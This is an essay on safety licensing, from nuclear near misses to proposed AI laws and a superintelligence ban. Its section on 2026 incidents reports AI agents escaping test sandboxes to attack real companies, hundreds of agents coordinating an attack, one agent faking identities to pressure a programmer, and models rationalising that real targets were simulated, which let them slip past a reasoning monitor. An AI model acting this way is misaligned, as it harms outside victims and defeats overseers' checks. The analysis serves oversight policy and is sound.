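During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the war alarm instead at a Wisconsin airfield, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway. An officer drove out and stopped them.

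In January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. If a bomb had exploded, the mission could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent, because both the radar and the bomber would have gone silent, just as in a real attack.

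Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He also found that the military learned less than it could have, because the people who reported incidents often had reasons to play them down. Leveson and colleagues object that the near misses can also be taken as evidence that the weapons were well defended. One way to choose between these readings is to look at what prevented the disaster. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, it dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. A near miss is much less reassuring when disaster was prevented by a single switch, or by an officer with a fast car, than when it was prevented by several independent barriers.

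The United States stopped its routine flights of armed bombers after the Thule crash, seven years after the one at Goldsboro. Near misses did change the practice, but only after the same kind of accident had happened again.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and most studies have found no clear harm to public health.

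A valve of the same kind had stuck 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake. They noticed it after about 20 minutes, and their reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send out new instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got them.

The accident had a much larger effect than the near miss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued no new operating licenses for about a year. It required clearer control rooms, better training and new emergency plans, and stationed inspectors permanently at every plant. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose grades affect what a plant pays for insurance. Owners had reason to cooperate because another meltdown anywhere in the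 country might have closed all their plants.

Plants still under construction needed expensive changes and took years longer to finish. But the accident can't explain all of the industry's troubles. Construction costs had already more than doubled in real terms during the 1970s, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978.

The new rules probably made reactors safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, although growing experience must have helped. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, a hundred reactors would have a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be about 41%.

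So a licensing regime can become stricter and stay that way for decades, but still fail in particular cases. In 2001 the NRC learned that a part on top of some reactors was cracking, and asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the reactor's next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

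The inspection, finished in March, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a centimeter thick to hold back the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare the owner money. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the NRC ordered regular inspections of the same part at similar reactors. People learned more from this near miss than from the one in 1977, perhaps because a hole in a reactor is hard to explain away and the whole industry heard about it.

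Financial pressure does not always make a plant less safe. Starting in 1999, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies lost money whenever a reactor stood idle, while the utilities had been able to pass many costs on to their customers. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the records of reactors that were sold with those that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales and electricity output rose.

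Hausman's measures included fires and unplanned shutdowns, which endanger the plant and cost its owner money. They are a weaker guide to meltdown precautions, which cost money every year and may never be needed. Her result suggests that license holders will take precautions that also keep the business running, so inspectors are most useful for checking the ones that don't.

### Loosening the rules again

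Congress began to relax nuclear regulation openly and with support from both parties. A 2024 law, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

President Trump went much further in an executive order on May 23, 2025. The order required the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and within 12 months whether an old one may keep running. The agency may pause these deadlines only if the applicant has failed to do its part. The order also called for limits on the fees the NRC can charge for a review, which makes a long review costly for the agency. It directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026.

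Reviews had already become faster. NRC staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. That may simply reflect greater efficiency, but a fixed deadline is a risky way to achieve it, since the FDA had more safety problems with drugs it approved just before its own deadlines. Developers can also build some test reactors without going through the NRC, because the Energy Department authorizes them itself. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security rules for these reactors without announcing the changes.

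The 2024 law and the executive order are too public and too sweeping to count as drift, and some of the old rules may have deserved to be removed. The Energy Department's unannounced cuts are closer to drift, because hardly anyone outside the department could object to them.

American nuclear rules tightened after an accident and loosened a generation later. Offshore drilling rules changed faster, tightening in 2016 and loosening in 2019. Fading memory doesn't explain the timing. American demand for electricity hardly grew for about fifteen years after 2007, and nuclear rules stayed strict even as the Three Mile Island accident grew more distant. The major loosening came when forecasts of demand rose, partly because of AI data centers. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft. Japan also kept its old reactors running longer after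 fuel prices rose. Forgetting an accident probably makes it easier to relax a rule, while a shortage gives politicians a reason to do it.

### How much a regular review can achieve

The timing of repairs to safeguards affects the long-term risk of disaster. Suppose a licensed technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in its first year. If the safeguards hold, the yearly chance stays at 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the safeguards weaken so that the yearly chance grows by a fifth each year, the ten-year chance rises to 23%. If a review restores the weakening safeguards every three years, the yearly chance goes from 1% to 1.2% to 1.44% before returning to 1%, and the ten-year chance is 11%.

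| Safeguards | Chance of disaster in year ten | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at full strength | 1% | 9.6% |
| Weaken, with a review every three years | 1% | 11% |
| Weaken, with a review every five years | 2.1% | 14% |
| Weaken, with no review | 5.2% | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a regime can tolerate some weakening if someone corrects it often enough. The three-year review removes nearly nine-tenths of the added risk, but it has to restore the original standard, not just last year's.

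Without a review, a country may not tighten its rules until a disaster happens. In this example, the chance that one has happened passes 50% in the fifteenth year. After the disaster, the country tightens its rules and the risk falls back to 1%. Nuclear power and aviation have worked somewhat like this. Their accidents were terrible for the victims, but the countries survived.

### If the first disaster cannot be survived

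If the first disaster destroys a society, that society can't repair its licensing regime afterward. Several AI researchers fear a disaster on that scale, for instance if people lost control of a very capable AI system.

If that is possible, even perfectly maintaining the original safeguards is not enough. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over a century. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total stays below 10% however long the regime lasts. Each review would therefore have to strengthen the safeguards beyond their original level, which is harder politically than restoring them, because no disaster has shown that the old ones were too weak.

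Regulators would have to learn from near misses instead, as aviation has done. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a system that lets pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and passes the lessons on to everyone.

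### AI's near misses in 2026

AI developers had a series of such warnings in 2026, when models being tested for hacking skills broke into real companies' systems. These were accidents for the companies affected, but they also count as near misses because a more capable model might have done much more harm.

In the first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI said that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them had joined the attack.

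The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. The company reached two of the three affected organizations before it published its account on July 30, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

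That internal search missed some records and overlooked a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside inspector, to examine. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and published these results on September 9.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught its case sooner. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, starting three days earlier. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several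 cases avoiding it had depended on human vigilance because there was no technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The same safeguard therefore gave less protection as the danger grew, even though the rules had not changed.

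Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). It promised a report once it had finished investigating (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, which Google confirmed on September 18, the day the Wall Street Journal reported it (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The company that ran the tests said that in late July it had notified the AI developers involved, so Google had apparently kept its case from the public for about seven weeks.

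The same testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes the four Anthropic cases as a fault in the supply chain for testing. A shared supplier can make several companies' precautions fail together, much as cold weather disabled both seals in Challenger's booster joint, but one correction at the supplier can also protect them all. Sabin reports that Irregular said it had fixed every known problem by September.

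### What the companies learned

Anthropic changed its diagnosis as it investigated further. In July it blamed the tests more than the models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to do harm to finish a task. When it replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Had Anthropic kept its first diagnosis, it might have fixed the internet connection without addressing the models' behavior.

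Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of protection. It now uses an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asks outside testers to seal off their systems by default, check the seal before each test, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and make sure the task has a solution. Testers may have internet access only if Anthropic agrees that they can reliably stop a model that exceeds its limits. AISI also introduced live monitoring and now requires a reason for each grant of internet access.

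These are substantial changes for a few weeks' work, and they came faster than the military's did after Goldsboro, but they are incomplete. Anthropic checked whether its new safeguards would have caught the earlier break-ins. The live monitor did well, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the worst case because it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken argument that the target was simulated. The model and the safeguard failed for the same reason, which is the kind of linked failure that worried Perrow. In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the target was simulated, which was true in this test, so it is hard to know how they would treat a real target.

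Outside investigators have had very different levels of access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. For the investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR a wide range of records and to let employees share confidential information. METR (2026) also initially searched its own tests and found no evidence that an agent had attacked outsiders.

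Most of these discoveries followed from OpenAI's decision to publish. Most of the victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not been looking for break-ins before July 23. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the faulty tests might have continued with more capable models.

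## Designs for licensing AI developers, and the case for a ban

The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were developing and testing their models, so a license covering only release would have come too late to prevent them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law should cover the earlier stages too. Harm before release is one of several differences between AI and drugs that a license has to allow for.

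### How AI compares with drugs

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval workable. They left open whether AI would meet more of them later, so the comparison needs updating.

Drug approval depends on an identifiable product. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. An AI model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to software that lets it act, and each change can alter its risks. AI is probably even harder to treat as one identifiable product than it was in 2024, because more of a system's ability now comes from that software and from how long the model works on a problem. Testing a single agent would have revealed little about what the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could do together.

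The companies are easier to identify. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Far more businesses adapt these developers' models for their own customers, and they often know too little about a model to test it properly.

Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have measured such damage for decades, so a trial with enough patients gives a usable estimate of the risk. But nobody has a complete list of the dangers of AI, let alone their probabilities. Testers who attack a model to find its faults tend to look for the ones they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing methods have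 improved since 2024, but models have also become better at recognizing a test.

A company can hardly hide a drug trial, because hospitals and outside statisticians take part. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug, partly because insurers wouldn't pay for it. But AI companies test models on their own computers and decide what outsiders may see. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. The development of the largest AI models is easier to watch than their testing, because it requires huge data centers whose owners could report who is using them.

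Finally, drug approval relies on institutions outside the regulator. Drug companies are few enough to supervise, and doctors decide which patients get an approved drug. Frontier AI developers are also few, which makes supervision easier, but no profession decides who can use their models.

AI therefore meets the conditions about companies and data centers much better than those about products and risks. This is a reason to license the company as well as the model. The fit on products and risks could improve, because regulation can create some of the conditions it needs. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI, describes how an American company in 1937 checked a new liquid medicine only for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to demand evidence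 of safety, and much of today's system for testing drugs developed under that power.

### Why fixed thresholds age

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of roughly tenfold a year. Length here is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software.

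Suppose a law requires a license for any model that can complete 40-hour tasks, because only one or two models can. A year later, the best models might manage 400-hour tasks, and dozens of cheaper ones might have passed 40. The regulator would spend its time on fairly ordinary models and have no rule that singled out the most dangerous. The length of task the leading models could complete would grow by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month review, and a hundredfold over a two-year license if the trend continued, which is not certain. METR's figure shows how quickly a regulator's knowledge goes out of date, though it does not measure danger directly.

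Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out that autumn, was almost certainly below the threshold, even though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will start to cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

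It isn't clear what should count toward a model's training total. Developers use models to write training material for other models, restart failed training runs, and try techniques that turn out to be useless. The law would have to say whether to count each of these. If models begin to learn continuously from their users, training may never end. Companies could exploit each ambiguity to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would spend their time checking companies' calculations.

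Somebody therefore has to update the threshold, and whoever does so could also weaken it. One safeguard would be to let the regulator require licenses for more models on its own, but allow exemptions only by a public vote of the legislature.

### Building a license part by part

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. A developer would then remain under supervision even if it distilled a small model or kept a powerful one for its own use. It might try to avoid the rules by moving its research to a subsidiary or contractor, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together. The rules would not cover a small company that made a dangerous discovery cheaply.

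Salvador's plan instead licenses each large model, and much of its procedure comes from the FAA's approval of aircraft designs. The regulator must issue a training authorization before training begins. The authorization covers the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof that the agreed security is in place. Licensing therefore covers the risks of theft and accidents during development.

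*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, would require licenses for data centers as well as developers. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and its data center would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A center at that limit would take about three years to train a model at the training threshold, so an unlicensed center would be a poor place to train one in secret. But roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, are enough to reach the limit. The regulator would therefore have to supervise many ordinary data centers, and could have too few inspectors to do it well.

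The burden of proof matters as much as the scope. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval before a new drug could be sold and gave the agency 180 days to act on an application. An AI law should start from the later rule, so that a developer can't release a model just because an overworked official hasn't replied.

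Salvador would have the regulator write a list of specific requirements, called the certification basis, while the model is being trained. Meanwhile, the developer would plan an experiment to prove that the model meets each requirement. Because the list is written before the results are known, neither side can easily adjust the standard to fit the results. But the FAA process on which he based the plan also approved the 737 MAX, after Boeing had described its new software as part of an old system. Outside experts should therefore be able to add requirements that the developer did not suggest.

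ControlAI's plan includes a third license, for applications built on a licensed model. An application would be approved automatically if it was "substantially similar" to an existing one and added no significant capability. This exception is a weakness, because medical device makers use nearly the same wording to get devices cleared by comparison with a predicate, an earlier device that may itself have been cleared that way. The exception would be much safer if officials had to compare every application with one that had been fully tested.

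The main pending proposal on testing is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license independent verification organizations, and every very large developer would have to hire one to assess its safety framework continuously. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this approach because the law would not have to contain detailed technical standards that soon go out of date. That is an advantage, but developers would hire their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories hired their auditors, unless Congress let the regulator assign them. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework gives the federal government a part in the testing, and the government's results would provide a check on the private verifiers' results (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria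 Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Few proposals say how long a license should last. A license of many years would suit a power station better than an AI developer, and even annual renewal may be too slow for a developer if AI systems take over more of the research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to tell the government every quarter how far they had automated their research and how closely people still supervised it. They would also report any major change within four business days. Frequent reports would take less work than frequent renewals, and the regulator could learn from them when an assessment of a company was out of date, though it would need enough staff to read them.

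The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, says the bill defines a loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. This broad wording would let officials act on a near miss. It could also give them a pretext for acting against a company they disliked, since most models do something unintended every day.

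A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. At the maximum fine, a developer whose model earns $100 million a week, or about $14 million a day, would lose money by refusing, but one whose model earned twice as much could pay the fine and still make a profit. The order would also not affect copies of an open model on other people's computers.

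ControlAI would give the shutdown power to a board of experts within an independent agency. Commissioners from both parties would lead the agency for staggered terms. This would make it harder for one president to control the agency, but the FCC has a similar structure and its chairman still pressured broadcasters. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. ControlAI would fund the regulator with industry fees and cites the FDA as a model. Fees would spare the agency an annual budget fight, provided that companies didn't get promises of faster reviews in return, as drug companies did.

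ControlAI does not say in its outline who would hear an appeal. Aviation offers a good model. If the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days and settle the whole appeal within 60. It is a separate agency with its own technical staff, so it can judge the FAA's evidence independently. An AI developer would need a decision about as quickly.

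### One developer, from application to renewal

The parts are easier to judge together. Suppose a company called Alder spends $2 billion a year on AI research, and the law requires a license above $1 billion. Alder submits its security plans, its rules for using unreleased models and the names of the managers who can halt a training run. Inspectors then try to break into its systems and manage to copy a protected file. The regulator refuses the license until Alder fixes the fault, then grants it for one year.

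In March Alder asks the regulator for permission to train a new model. It predicts that the finished model will complete hacking tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and it agrees to pause if the model passes 30 hours. Halfway through training, the model reaches 35, so Alder has to stop and report. Without the agreed limit, it could have argued that 35 was hardly different from 30 while thousands of expensive chips stood idle. The regulator lets training resume once Alder has disconnected its test computers from the internet and an outside engineer has confirmed it.

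The regulator assigns one group to test the finished model for three months, with access to its internal workings, and another to repeat a random fifth of the tests. Both find that the model exceeds its instructions more often than the certification basis allows. Alder replies that customers are waiting and that a rival has already released something similar. The regulator still refuses approval and publishes its reasons. Alder trains the model for another six weeks, and it passes.

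Alder then updates the model every month. Each update is small, but the third takes the model's hacking score more than 10% above the tested version's, so it needs a new test. In October one of Alder's agents enters another company's computers. Alder reports this within a day, and the regulator suspends the feature responsible. Alder appeals to a separate board, which lets the suspension stand for 30 days and requires a judge's approval for any extension.

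At renewal, Alder must show again that it meets every condition. A team that has never worked on Alder's file repeats the attempted break-in. The regulator also publishes a list of every requirement it has waived for any company during the year, which would let outsiders see the license weakening in time to object.

This process would have delayed Alder by at least four and a half months. At the pace METR measured, the length of task the best foreign models could complete would more than double in that time. Alder would certainly tell Congress so, and Congress might be persuaded. The design can't stop politicians from wanting to relax the rules, but it can force them to do it openly.

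### The law in December 2026

No American or European law yet requires a company to go through anything like this. Existing laws mostly require developers to explain and report what they do.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
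| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
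| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Report incidents and submit to independent assessment | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut models down, and obey orders to do so | $20 million per day for defying an order |

The European law comes closest to controlling the product. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although it does not approve models in advance. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's largest fine.

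New York weakened its law before it took effect. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines by 90%, and brought the bill close to California's law. This was an open political bargain rather than drift, but it suggests that the power to refuse permission is often the first provision lawmakers give up. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the Illinois legislature later passed a similar bill that adds independent audits.

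The effects of these laws depend heavily on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) stresses in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will influence AI policy well beyond the state. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, so the threshold will at least get regular public review.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill ties coverage to research spending, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. That would be simpler for developers, but it would leave the public without state rules to fall back on if Congress later relaxed the national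 standards or a president stopped enforcing them.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. They too planned to override state laws. That month, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

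### The case for banning superintelligence

Some people think that no license could make the most advanced AI safe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI systems more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

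The best argument for a ban is that applicants for a license should have to show that their product is safe enough, and nobody knows how to show this for a system that can outthink its testers and may recognize every test. An agency that could license such a system would sooner or later face an applicant with a plausible safety case, a close competitor and a government that wanted the technology. If the agency approved an unsafe system, there might be no chance to learn from the mistake. A ban would also prevent the growth of an industry that could lobby for looser rules.

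A supporter of licensing can reply that an honest regulator would refuse every application until somebody had proof of safety, so the license would work as a ban for as long as one was needed. This is right in principle, but in practice a few officials can lift a licensing restriction by accepting a weak safety case, perhaps in a confidential meeting, while lifting a statutory ban requires a vote of the legislature. That extra obstacle seems worth having for a danger that a society could face only once.

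Defining the banned product is harder. ControlAI's plan, which combines licenses with a ban, says that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". Models already beat people at some tasks and fail at others, so officials would have to decide which tasks count and on how many a model may outperform people. If they waited for a clear case, they could be too late. Banning precursors solves the timing problem but may cover too much. A November article in Reason magazine argued that the Sanders bill would criminalize today's AI. ControlAI would likewise forbid using AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Leading developers already do this, and a ban on ordinary practice creates strong pressure for exceptions.

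Exceptions can weaken a ban. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s under an international moratorium, but the underlying treaty lets each government permit its citizens to kill whales for research. Japan used this clause to catch hundreds of whales a year and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic program was not for scientific research. Japan started a revised program the next year, then left the treaty in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Even so, the moratorium achieved a lot, because far fewer whales are killed now than before it.

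The ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, became stricter instead. Rich countries had to stop most uses by 2005, but governments could request exemptions for crops that had no practical alternative. They had to reapply for each year, and an international panel of experts checked whether an alternative had appeared. American exemptions fell from more than 9,000 tonnes in 2005 to almost nothing by 2017. Substitutes helped farmers, while whalers had none. The rules probably mattered too, because Japan judged its own permits while American growers had to prove their case to outsiders every year.

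Safety researchers would want exceptions to a ban on superintelligence, and armies would probably demand them. The whaling treaty shows the danger of letting each government decide what counts as research. An exception should expire after a year unless the holder proves to an outside body that they still need it. A ban with such exceptions contains a small licensing regime and needs inspectors who can resist the same pressures.

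Enforcement also depends on how someone might build superintelligence. If it takes a hundred times more computing power than today's largest models, governments could watch data centers much as they watch uranium enrichment plants. But neither a ban nor a license would reliably stop it if all it takes is a better algorithm. Reasoning models are a discouraging precedent. About four months after OpenAI showed its first one in September 2024, university researchers added some reasoning ability to an existing model for less than $5,000.

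### The case for doing without a license

Opponents of licensing fear the veto it gives officials, and events in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly officials may use one. They also fear that licensing gives companies a reason to court those officials and keep out competitors. They would rather make developers pay for harm, require them to disclose risks, or let many people develop AI in the open, none of which would let a single agency decide which models may exist.

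Liability is attractive because a developer usually knows more about its model than any regulator, and the risk of a lawsuit gives it a reason to use that knowledge. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability could work well for frequent, moderate harms, such as bad medical advice.

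Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. It would not pay $1 billion to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer could cover the full amount.

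Liability rules, like licensing, can weaken under pressure from an industry. In 1957 Congress limited what American nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because they were unwilling to build reactors without a cap. The cap may have been necessary. The law was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to 2065.

The case for transparency measures is stronger. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules, whistleblower protection and secure ways to share information, which governments can adopt immediately without greatly hindering innovation. These would give officials the knowledge to design a better license later, or to discover that they don't need one. The break-ins support this view, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI published its own case. But a reporting rule would not have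 prevented the first break-in, and a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

Voluntary rules would interfere even less. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open. Companies can write and revise technical standards more quickly and easily than Congress, but they can also withdraw them more easily, as four companies did with their promises to pause. Even when companies ask for regulation, they are often vague about what they want. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the recent positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety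 of proposals but no clear rules.

Open development is the most direct alternative to official control. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a coming conflict between security officials, who fear that powerful models will arm the state's enemies, and people who find the likely restrictions illiberal and dangerous. Open models let outsiders study faults that a company might hide, and nobody can cut off a journalist or a foreign hospital that has its own copy. These are good reasons to leave developers of most models alone, but they are much less persuasive for a model that could help a small group cause a pandemic, because nobody can recall the copies if the decision to release it was wrong.

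Carpenter and Ezell note that approval regulation usually exists alongside other rules. An American drug company needs the FDA's approval, must report side effects and can still face lawsuits. An AI law could similarly exempt most models, require disclosure and liability above a modest threshold, and reserve licenses for the few developers whose mistakes nobody could undo or pay for. Legislators who begin with disclosure alone should set a date for deciding on liability and licensing. By then, the developers will be larger and better able to resist new rules.
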